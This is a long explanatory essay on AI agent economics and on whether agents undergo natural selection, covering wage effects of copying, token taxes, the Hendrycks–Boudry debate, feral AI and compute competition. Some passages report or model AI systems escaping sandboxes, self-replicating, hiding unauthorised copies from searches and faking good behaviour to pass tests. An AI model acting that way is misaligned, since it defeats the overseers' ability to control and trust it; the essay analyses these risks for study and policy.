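Many of Hanson's predictions about how emulations would live assume that they would behave like typical humans, so Caplan's objection weakens those predictions. It doesn't weaken the argument about wages, because docile workers would accept low pay more readily than the contract lawyer would. Copying them would therefore bring earnings down at least as far.

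### Innovation and slow construction

Average income rises whenever output grows faster than population, as Bostrom points out, so fast enough innovation could in principle keep copies well paid. New methods might make each agent's work more valuable before competition from new copies could erase the gain.

Construction is slower than copying software. Caplan lists zoning rules, natural resources and other bottlenecks that would delay an economy of emulations, and would be amazed if such an economy even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson, by contrast, assumes the economy would double every month. Each copy needs hardware, so if Caplan is right, the population of copies can't explode in the way Bostrom describes.

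When innovation makes an agent-hour more valuable and chips remain scarce, chip owners gain more than the copies do, because people who want to run more copies bid up the rent on chips. If only one lineage has an improvement, however, its owner can earn more than the rent until rivals catch up, and a company that keeps innovating may stay ahead for years. Innovation can therefore delay the Malthusian result for a leading model while copies of older models already earn little more than the cost of their compute.

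### Property and trade

Falling wages need not make people poorer. Hanson argues that copying increases total wealth, so people who own a broad mix of assets could gain more from their investments than they lose in pay. Caplan agrees and objects to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized". He argues that nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90 per cent of today's financial assets and housing. People with only their labour to sell would have no such gains, and Hanson told io9 that they might or might not receive charity.

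Trade protects people less than ownership does. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that smart machines will always complement some people's work, and that those people will become extremely wealthy and hire others for personal services. Cowen is right that people can gain from trade even with machines that do everything better, but those gains don't guarantee a living wage. In the Korinek example, people work alongside more productive machines and earn a quarter of what they need to survive.

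Property protects people only as long as others respect it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) rejects the idea that humans would by default remain well-off owners in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start. Bostrom lists theft, coups and unfair laws among the ways more productive agents could take over property. Caplan estimates the risk using Hanson's assumption that emulations think much faster than people. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about 100 generations pass in one human year, the yearly risk is around 40 per cent. This calculation assumes that surviving one generation does not change the risk in the next, but institutions that survive the first few might become safer.

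Claims on property could also change peacefully, without theft. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds with unusually strong moral claims to resources, partly because mass production would let so many benefit. A society that accepted such claims might move away from the combination that supports the most humans.

### Limits and taxes on copying

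Governments could forbid copying or limit the number of copies. Hanson expected that a ban in one country would move uploads to another, and that some owners would make copies in secret. *The Age of Em* adds that a worldwide limit would need strong surveillance. A minimum wage would also encourage secret copying, because the further it rises above the market wage, the more an employer gains from hidden copies.

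Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about local taxes. A country that gives up some productivity to protect a way of life falls behind countries that don't, so he thinks only a "singleton" could control the process for long. A singleton is a world order with a single highest decision-making power, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance. Local rules may still work for a long time if the countries that adopt them control scarce chips or the most valuable customers.

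If politicians must act, Hanson would rather they tax copies and pay the proceeds to people who lose from copying. He notes that such a tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich, if we count each copy separately.

For today's agents, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. The company that provides a model would pay a percentage of each bill, such as 10 cents on a dollar. Cloud companies would check the reported token counts, apply standard rates if the checks failed, and inspect the system as a last resort. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the tokens, so a provider couldn't avoid it by moving its data centre. How to tax people who run models on their own hardware remains an unsolved problem.

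The supply of hardware determines who would bear such a tax. If hardware is plentiful, a 10 per cent tax raises the price of an agent-hour from $2.05 to about $2.26, and customers buy fewer hours. If the amount of hardware is fixed and every use is taxed, the same number of agents keep running and customers still pay $10, of which the chip's owner receives $9.09 and the government gets the rest. The actual proposal exempts businesses that use tokens to make other products, so owners could avoid part of the loss by renting their chips for untaxed work.

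## Whether software agents undergo natural selection

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. If the owners of every kind of agent run ten times as many copies next year, the population grows but its make-up stays the same, so that growth is not natural selection. Several writers argue that competition between AI companies could start natural selection among agents, or already has, and that it would favour agents that are bad for people. Their critics reply that people still choose which agents to copy, much as farmers choose which cows to breed.

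### Three conditions and an equation

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must survive or reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation). These conditions don't require genes or living things, so software can meet them too. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) replaces heredity with the weaker condition that later versions resemble earlier ones, whether through copying, imitation or reuse of parts.

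Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents on one model. Half of them have a prompt telling them to run every test before reporting a bug as fixed, and half don't. A year later the company runs 400 agents. If it has doubled both groups, the population has grown without any selection. If it now runs 150 careful agents and 250 quick ones, the careful share has fallen from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

Biologists keep track of such changes with the Price equation. Let z be a trait, here 1 for a careful agent and 0 for a quick one, and let w be the number of descendants an agent leaves:

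change in average z = [covariance of w and z + average of (w × Δz)] ÷ average w

The covariance shows whether agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. Careful agents leave 1.5 each and quick ones 2.5, so the covariance is −0.25. Dividing by the average of 2 gives −0.125, which is the fall of 12.5 percentage points in the careful share. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its descendants. If someone rewrites the careful prompt and 15 of the 150 new copies lose the instruction about tests, the careful share falls by another 3.75 percentage points.

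When all the agents are identical, z doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero however fast they multiply. But a nonzero covariance doesn't prove selection. If a power cut hits a data centre that runs mostly careful agents, their share falls by chance, which biologists call drift.

Drift can look a lot like selection in a small population. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a control group of 20 agents, removing two at random each round and replacing them with agents whose prompts were rewritten versions of other randomly chosen agents' prompts. After 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 original prompts still had descendants. The agents' accuracy at arithmetic had risen from 38 to 67 per cent, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. If the rise was real, the rewriting must have caused it, because accuracy had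 no effect on which agents survived.

### Copies, prompts, models and firms

All three conditions have to hold for the same kind of thing. In a summary of the argument for general readers, the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds variation among models such as GPT and Claude, and heredity in the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but differential success among the companies that win or lose the AI race (Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*). A company can win with a model it bought from somebody else, so it is better to check all three conditions separately at each level.

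| What people copy | What varies | What later versions inherit | Why some spread more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies of one agent | Only their tasks and records | The same files | No inherited difference to favour |
| Prompts, memories and tools | Wording, saved notes, code | The text or code itself | Users reuse what works |
| Fine-tuned and distilled models | Skills and habits | The parent's weights, or its style of answer | Downloads and sales |
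| Model families | Design and training data | Code, data and methods | Customers and research budgets |
| Firms | Strategy and rules | Routines that outlast staff | Profit and investment |

The running copies of one agent don't meet the conditions for natural selection because they have no inherited differences. Each copy builds up its own record as it works, but if new copies start from the original files, what a copy has learned is lost when it stops. A thousand such copies are more like the cells of one body than a thousand animals. They also share weaknesses. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a fault in a lineage's shared weights or infrastructure can affect all its instances at once.

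Prompts and tools meet the conditions much more easily, since anyone can change a prompt in a minute and pass the new version on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say agents can also pass on memories, code and adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model). They describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. During that run the agent is only learning, but if its owner starts fifty new agents from the improved version, they inherit what it learned, whereas animals don't pass on what they learn through their DNA. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls such inheritance of acquired improvements Lamarckian, after an early theory of evolution, and studies how it changes the speed of adaptation.

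Developers make a fine-tuned model by training an existing one further on a narrower set of examples, and a distilled model by training it on another model's answers. Both kinds resemble their parents and spread at different rates. Lewontin's conditions allow variation from any source, and the thousands of developers who fine-tune an open model supply plenty. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation isn't naturally present in modern AI, because a single large model can't generate variants of itself, but that limit applies only to a single file of weights.

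Model families change in larger steps. Hendrycks notes that even when a company trains a new model from scratch, it reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before. His example from outside AI is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft then concentrated on Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. The technology behind Chrome replaced Internet Explorer's, but Microsoft is still in business.

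Selection among firms doesn't guarantee selection among agents. If firms with quick, careless agents grow faster than others, those agents will spread with them. But rivals can adopt the same agents within days, and then the firms no longer differ in the agents they use.

### Learning and breeding

Training looks a little like selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats a neural network's random starting values as a stock of variation. Training then strengthens the patterns that reduce errors and weakens the others. However, training has no built-in way to produce new variation, and it begins and ends with one model. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) similarly separates adaptation inside one system from evolution in a population of systems. Only a population can satisfy Lewontin's conditions as applied to agents.

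Deliberate breeding does satisfy them. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with methodical selection, in which breeders choose animals to produce a particular result. He then described unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. A developer that tests fifty versions of an agent and releases one is practising methodical selection. Customers who keep the agents they like and drop the rest are practising something closer to unconscious selection, since few of them are thinking about the next generation of agents.

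### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) goes further and calls some misalignment (a mismatch between an AI's behaviour and what people want) inevitable given natural selection.

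Hendrycks supports the premise about competition with a story of gradual delegation. At first, a company's staff check everything its AI produces. After months without a correction, the checks seem like a waste of money, and the company drops them. It gives the AI vaguer goals, then a bank account and power over other AIs. Companies and armies that refuse to do the same fall behind. Later, AIs design their own successors, perhaps modifying themselves hundreds of times an hour, and the original designers' intentions matter less and less. Hendrycks acknowledges that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition behind this process.

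Each step is plausible, but a company that hands its advertising to an AI still chooses which AI to use. Competition limits the company to agents that keep it in business, and it has to accept a trait it would rather avoid only if all of those agents share that trait.

The premise about selfishness depends on Hendrycks's unusual definition, in which a selfish agent behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. The lions don't have to understand why this helps their genes to spread. Hendrycks says an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job is often selfish in this sense too.

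In his main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Suppose that skipping a legally required check saves $1,000 a job and the fine is $50,000. If inspectors catch one violation in 100, the expected fine is $500 and skipping the check is profitable. If they catch one in 20, the expected fine is $2,500 and skipping it loses money. The second agent, if it calculates well, will then obey the law too and have no advantage over the first. It may even be at a disadvantage if customers prefer an agent they don't have to watch.

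Animals help relatives who share their genes and partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either reason for helping would protect people from AIs that share no genes with them and eventually need nothing from them. He also expects that a few careful developers could not solve the problem alone, because less altruistic agents would outcompete theirs.

### AI as a domesticated species

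Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this tells us much about which traits will spread. The conditions are a minimum, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed several further ways in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, variation is small and undirected, traits pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses which variants succeed. AI engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rival models, which mixes the lines of descent.

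Boudry and Friederich focus most on who does the selecting. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient. Dogs that attack people usually leave no puppies. AI is domesticated in the same sense, because developers decide which models to train, change and release, and they try to remove models that deceive or threaten users.

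Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders selecting potatoes for other qualities have also sometimes accidentally produced poisonous varieties, because they didn't know which genes they were reactivating. Boudry and Friederich concede that developers understand today's AI systems about as poorly, but don't think this makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

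They cite aviation to show that ruthless competition can make products safer. Airlines compete hard, and passengers and regulators punish those that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. The example is a good answer to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but the argument is strongest where customers can see the failures and suffer from them. Airline passengers are on the plane when it crashes, whereas an agent that sends persuasive but false messages may harm people who never bought it.

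A cleverer AI could also fake good behaviour to pass its breeders' tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. They are right about an agent that deceives in order to survive, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour that isn't deliberate. Hendrycks lists appearing useful, alongside being useful, as a trait likely to spread. If reviewers can't tell a finished job from one that only looks finished, they will sometimes keep an agent that produces unfinished work, even if it has no desire to be kept.

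Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if they "went feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They doubt that natural selection would last even then, because very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a case of this kind, in which AIs design their descendants while people decide, at least at first, which lineages get compute.

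### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control weakens. These are close to domestication and ferality, respectively. One of the paper's examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a computer program in which small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites of those parasites, although nobody had given the code a goal.

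The paper suggests that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. The paper also argues that domestication is a poor guide because breeders and AI developers select for different traits. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control. Higher milk yield doesn't help a cow escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it to deceive people and get away.

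They add that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This can happen quickly. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of an agent are running and ten of them have an inherited trick for hiding. A search deletes 95 per cent of the others and none of the ten. About 50 ordinary copies survive, so hidden copies now make up 17 per cent of the total. If the survivors multiply back to 1,000 and the search runs again, the hidden share reaches 80 per cent. If the survivors can't get more compute between searches, they can't multiply, and the number of hidden copies stays at ten.

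Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed human players and are as easy to switch off as ever. The comparison is only partly convincing, since an agent with a browser and a bank account can do far more than a chess program, which can only choose moves. Quillette published a magazine version of his essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS published a condensed version in July as *Domesticated, not feral*.

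Müller and his co-authors had also objected that no central breeder exists. Anyone can copy and modify open models, and even if AI companies select for docility, social media platforms may select for engagement and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that these are many breeders with different tastes, like the people who bred most dogs and crops. He doesn't deny that some of the results would be harmful, and compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. In his view, the harm comes from what people want, and talk of selfish AI only obscures this.

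The two sides also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. In this system, coding agents modify themselves to produce new versions, and the system keeps an archive of the results to build on. Müller and his co-authors treat it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it a breeding programme because success depends mostly on two sets of coding problems that people chose. He seems right about this system, since it automates the production of variants but its designers still decide what counts as success.

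In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. Developers can test only how a complex AI behaves, and tests easily miss rare disasters. For example, if an agent makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such error. Customers who then give the agent a million tasks a day will see about ten such errors daily. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

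Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that developers judge AI by its behaviour, but notes that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years. He also denies that language models really deceive anyone, because nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it fools a user, whereas a moth's genes spread when its wings mislead a bird. This last claim about models is too strong, since providers watch which models users like and may train later ones on the answers users preferred. A model that succeeds in flattering or misleading people can therefore influence its successors.

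A commenter on that essay cited a real escape in which OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, setting up a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. The incident is strong evidence that agents can get out of their developers' control, but it isn't yet an example of feral evolution, which would also require copies that persist, differ and pass on their differences.

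Rana and Singh, in a letter that PNAS published a week after the reply, ask how a regulator could tell when breeding has turned into something else. They propose checking each system for five properties:

- whether it can start new instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances;
- whether something produces variants, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
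- whether rewards, sales or the need to avoid detection favour some variants;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

This is more useful than judging "AI" as a whole, because ordinary systems already have several of these properties. Grimm, the hedge fund's tool for coding agents, can add instances on request and give later ones changed instructions, but it runs on its owner's account and a person directs it.

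### Facts and definitions

Part of the dispute is only about words. Boudry and Friederich call the question of whether breeding is a kind of natural selection "a merely verbal dispute". Under Lewontin's definition, breeding is natural selection, and prompts and models already undergo it. They mostly don't if the definition requires selection to be blind. The choice of definition doesn't change any prediction about which agents will spread. It is a mistake, though, to show that selection occurs in Lewontin's broad sense and then assume that it will have the usual results of blind selection, which Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of doing.

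"Selfish" also has more than one definition. Hendrycks uses it to describe behaviour, so an agent that spreads by taking people's jobs can qualify. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. A market could therefore favour agents that are selfish by Hendrycks's definition but have no wish to survive. "Domesticated" has no settled definition either. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the common view that domestic species are simply those under human control, and find that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others.

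In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Grant Ramsey and Tao criticize the focus on selfishness. Pilgrim and colleagues list the paper among warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution. Biology offers good reasons to separate danger from selfishness. The rabies virus has no goals, yet it evolved to manipulate the animals it infects, as Szathmáry's institute notes. An AI that copied itself efficiently could likewise use up electricity and chips that people need without any desire for power. Hendrycks could still call such an AI selfish, since his definition doesn't require intent, so this disagreement is also partly about word choice.

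Other disagreements are factual, and evidence could settle them: whether buyers keep choosing obedient agents when less obedient ones earn more, whether tests find bad traits before those traits spread, and whether selection for general ability makes agents harder to control. Hendrycks and the PNAS paper give more pessimistic answers than Boudry on all three, and examples from dogs, airlines and chess programs can't establish who is right about AI agents.

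The two sides also disagree about what to do while the facts are uncertain. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for many deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

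How easily agents could live in the wild depends on compute. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants become feral, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly suited to nature, but that many have escaped and thrived anyway. An escaped agent would need to steal, rent or borrow chips. An instance of a leading model needs a few dozen GPUs, which would be hard to use for long without anyone noticing. But capable open models already fit on a single consumer graphics card, and each efficiency gain would let unauthorised copies run on more computers.

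## Which agents survive when compute is scarce

When owners want to run more agents than the available chips can hold, and the chips go to whoever pays most, the agents that earn the most per unit of compute survive. They may not be the most capable agents. Ecologists have a similar rule for algae that compete for phosphorus. Since about 1990, researchers have watched small programs compete for processor time and memory.

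### Break-even rent

An agent's break-even rent is the highest compute rent at which it still pays for its own running:

break-even rent = (earnings per hour − costs other than compute) ÷ chips used

A simple example has two types of agent whose only cost is compute. Type A uses one chip and earns $3 an hour. Type B can do harder work and earns $8 an hour, but it needs four chips.

| Type | Earnings per hour | Chips | Break-even rent | Profit per hour at a rent of $2.50 |
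|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | 1 | $3 | $0.50 |
| B | $8 | 4 | $2 | −$2 |
| B, after engineers halve its compute | $8 | 2 | $4 | $3 |

At $2.50 a chip-hour, only A survives. B earns more than twice as much per copy as A, but its owner could make more by running four copies of A on the same chips.

Suppose the world has 1,000 chips and plenty of work for both types. The chips could run 1,000 copies of A, which would earn $3,000 an hour in total, or 250 copies of B, which would earn $2,000. As in the copying argument, competition to run more copies of A pushes the hourly rent for a chip up towards $3.

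B can disappear even if nobody compares the two types. Suppose each owner spends everything a lineage earns in one month on chip time for that lineage the next month. Whatever the rent, a dollar of chip time earns one and a half times as much when A uses it as when B does, so the ratio of A's chips to B's grows by half each month. If A starts with 10 per cent of the chips, it has 56 per cent after six months and over 93 per cent after a year.

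The same rule applies to variants of one agent that think for different lengths of time. In the earlier example of a firm with many identical tasks, agents that used one unit of compute produced more value per unit than agents that used two. They would therefore displace the more thorough agents if both sold their work at those values.

### When an efficiency gain changes the winner

If engineers halve the compute B needs, its break-even rent rises to $4. Its owners can then bid the rent above $3, at which point A no longer covers its rent. The efficiency gain halves the number of agents on the 1,000 chips, from 1,000 copies of A to 500 copies of B, because it makes a larger type of agent worth running.

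If an efficiency gain instead halves the compute that both types need, the break-even rents become $6 for A and $4 for B. A still outbids B if chips are scarce, but if anyone can rent another chip for $2.50, both types can now afford one. Efficiency gains can therefore help weaker competitors survive when hardware is plentiful, but when it is scarce, survival depends only on how the break-even rents rank.

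Efficiency gains, such as faster memory or speculative decoding, seldom help every agent equally. A new chip or new serving software can therefore change how agents rank even if the agents themselves have not changed.

### Competitive exclusion and R*

In ecology, competitive exclusion occurs when one species displaces another that depends on the same resource. Suppose two species of algae live on the phosphorus in a pond, and let F be the amount dissolved in the water. The thrifty species grows at a rate of 0.4 × F a day and dies at a rate of 0.2, so its population holds steady when F is 0.5. The fast species grows at a rate of 1 × F and dies at a rate of 0.8, so its population holds steady when F is 0.8. Ecologists call the resource level at which a species' population holds steady its R*.

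When phosphorus is plentiful, say at F = 2, the fast species grows twice as quickly as the thrifty one. But both use up phosphorus as they multiply, and the thrifty species keeps growing until F has fallen to 0.5. At that level the fast species shrinks by 0.3 a day until it is gone. The species with the lowest R* wins, even if it grew more slowly at first. The ecologist David Tilman developed a graphical theory of such contests in *Resources* (1980).

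A low R* corresponds to a high break-even rent. As the successful type multiplies, it makes phosphorus scarcer or compute more expensive, and the type that remains is the one that can survive on the least phosphorus or pay the most for compute.

Tests on living things have mostly supported the rule. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75 per cent of tests supported Tilman's predictions, and another in which 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting algae) strongly supported them. According to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, most of the tests covered grasslands and phytoplankton, so they provide little evidence of how quickly or completely exclusion would happen in a market. A company can borrow money to run an agent at a loss for months to win customers, for example, and its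 engineers can redesign a losing agent before it disappears.

### How several types can share the hardware

Most lakes have far more species of algae than limiting nutrients, although in theory no more species can coexist than there are limiting resources. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out this paradox in 1961. The explanations ecologists have found since have close counterparts among agents.

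The two-type example assumed unlimited work at a constant price. If A and B do different tasks, each additional copy lowers the price of its own kind of work and leaves the other kind alone. Let the first copy of A earn $5 an hour, with earnings falling by half a cent for each further copy, and let the first copy of B earn $16, with earnings falling by 8 cents for each further copy. The owners of 1,000 chips then divide them so that both types earn the same per chip:

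| | Copies of A | Copies of B | Chips used by B | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B needs four chips | 600 | 100 | 400 | $2.00 |
| B needs two chips | 680 | 160 | 320 | $1.60 |

Both types survive, and B's efficiency gain leads to more copies of both. Demand for B's work is inelastic once 100 copies are running, so B needs fewer chips than before and A uses the rest. If demand for B's work were elastic, B would take chips from A.

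Types that do equally valuable work can also coexist if they are limited by different resources. Suppose a rack has 100 units of memory and 100 units of arithmetic capacity. An agent with long records uses four units of memory and one of arithmetic, an agent that does heavy calculation uses one of memory and four of arithmetic, and each earns $5 an hour. The rack can hold 25 copies of either type alone or 20 copies of each together, and the mix earns $200 an hour instead of $125. Competition drives the hourly price of each unit of memory or arithmetic to $1, so both types just break even. A third type that earned $5.50 an hour and used three units of each resource would have to pay $6, so it would fail despite earning more than the others.

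With two scarce resources and constant earnings, at most two types of agent can last, apart from exact ties. Ecology has the same limit, and Tilman's theory also requires each species to consume more of the resource that limits it more, as *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* explains. The agents on the rack meet this condition, since the one that runs out of memory first also uses the most memory.

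An overlooked resource can let evenly matched competitors coexist. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes an experiment with two kinds of plankton that had almost the same R* for phosphorus. They settled at the same mixture from very different starting points because they absorbed different parts of the light spectrum. If only phosphorus had mattered, their shares should have drifted at random. Two agents that need the same number of chips might likewise coexist if one relies more on memory or network links.

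Conditions that vary over time or between places allow still more species to coexist. Agents, for example, may pay $2.50 a chip-hour by day and $1.50 at night. A can then run day and night, and the original four-chip B can run at night if its customers don't mind waiting until morning.

Quotas and ownership can protect B completely. Suppose a company gives each employee four free chips. An employee with many small jobs gets the most from four copies of A, which produce $12 of work an hour. An employee with one hard job gets $8 an hour from B and only $3 from A, so they have no reason to use A and leave the other three chips for a colleague. Someone who owns chips can also run B just because they prefer it. If the market rent is $3 per chip-hour, running B costs the owner $1 per chip-hour in lost income, which a rich company can afford for a long time. The 10,000 agents that worked on the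 Navier–Stokes problem didn't have to outbid customers' agents, because OpenAI decided how to use its own compute.

An agent's earnings can also depend on which other agents people use. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents of one type might work best with others of the same type, so that each sale makes the next copy more valuable. One type could then take over the market and keep out a rival that would earn more per chip if it were equally common. Two types could also coexist if one does especially well against the other in negotiations, because it would earn more as the other became more common. Hadfield and Koh treat competition's effect on the kinds of agents people build and deploy as an open question for economists.

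### Programs that bid for processor time

People bid for computer time long before AI agents existed. *A futures market in computer time* describes an auction in which the price moves with demand and more important projects get better access. A survey cited by CommerceNet traces the idea to the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland, who auctioned time on a shared computer in 1968.

In their 1988 paper *Markets and Computation*, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs should bid for computing resources themselves. The owners of processors and storage would charge programs for using them. The programs would pass these costs on to whatever they serve, perhaps with a royalty added, and the final user would pay for everything. Miller and Drexler argued that large networks were becoming too complicated for a central scheduler, which can't determine how urgent or valuable each program's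 work is. They also noted that copies of a specialised program can multiply almost instantly when demand rises, and that reducing their number later hurts nobody.

Their companion paper *Incentive Engineering* describes an auction in which the highest bidder for each short slice of processor time wins it and pays the second-highest bid. Each program therefore does best to bid what the slice is worth to it, which for an agent that sells its work is its break-even rent. In an auction between one copy of A and one of B, A would bid $3 per chip-hour, B would bid $2, and A would win and pay $2. If two copies of A competed for one chip, the price would be $3.

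In a simple auction, a program has to be running to change its bid, so a program whose first bid is too low never runs and can never raise it. Miller and Drexler compared this to auctioning "wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". They proposed letting bids rise automatically while a program waits. A bid that starts at zero and rises by one cent a second will beat a fixed bid of five cents after just over five seconds, as long as the program can pay. When every program uses the same starting bid and rate of increase, they take turns.

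Programs pay rent for storage, and those that can't pay have to leave memory, which clears out programs that nobody uses any more. If the system uses real money and owners watch for profits, the average price of processor time should settle near the cost of adding another processor. Hanson's argument about copying gives the same long-run result for uploads.

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler expected software agents to compete to maximise their performance per unit of system resources. A successful program could buy more processing power and copy itself with small variations. They thought this needed a currency that programs can't create, and illustrated the need with EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s. EURISKO evolved its own rules of thumb and gave more resources to those it rated as interesting. One rule got the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of every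 rule that scored well. When the money supply is fixed, a group of programs that only reward one another soon runs out of funds, because they still have to pay for processor time and receive no money from outside the group.

The currency solves that problem only if programs can't steal. Miller and Drexler wanted the computer to enforce property rights so strictly that theft would be as impossible as travelling faster than light. Today's agents run on ordinary systems with security flaws, and some of OpenAI's models have broken out of a sandbox. Fraud is harder to prevent even in principle because, as Miller and Drexler conceded, no official could detect all of it without understanding every promise one program makes to another.

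In *Spawn*, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) described a working market that let programs use idle time on a network of workstations. They tested it mainly with simulations that split into many independent parts, and studied prices, fairness and scaling, but not how programs might evolve. Most of today's agents don't bid for compute. Their owners pay a posted price per token or a subscription, and the provider decides whose request runs first. Under a flat subscription, a user has little reason to prefer an agent that saves compute, so the provider has to encourage efficiency through limits or prices.

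### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra (Spanish for "Earth") in about 1990, and Müller and colleagues used it as an example of an evolving ecosystem. Its programs have neither customers nor money. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray used a simulated machine partly because programs that evolved on real ones might turn into viruses that would be difficult to eradicate.

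Each program in Tierra has its own simulated processor, and the real processor runs each program in turn for a short time. When memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It takes the program at the top of its list, and new programs join at the bottom. Errors move a program up the list, so the reaper tends to remove faulty programs early and most others once they are old. "Without the reaper, the creatures would live forever", Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, and there would be no room for new ones.

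Ray wrote the first program, the 80-instruction ancestor, by hand. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, requests a block of memory of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. Its first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 copies fill enough of the memory that the reaper starts. Random errors in copying and storage produce the variation.

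The rule for sharing processor time strongly affects which programs survive. If every program gets an equal slice, small ones win because they have less to copy. Ray could remove this advantage by making slices proportional to a program's length. In several long runs with that rule, programs of 80 to 89 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over within one or two million steps. When Ray favoured large programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. The competing programs had the same ancestor each time, so this is good evidence that a scheduler's rules can matter as much as the programs. Similarly, an AI provider that gives each customer the same number of sessions, however much computing each customer uses, would favour different agents from one that charges per token.

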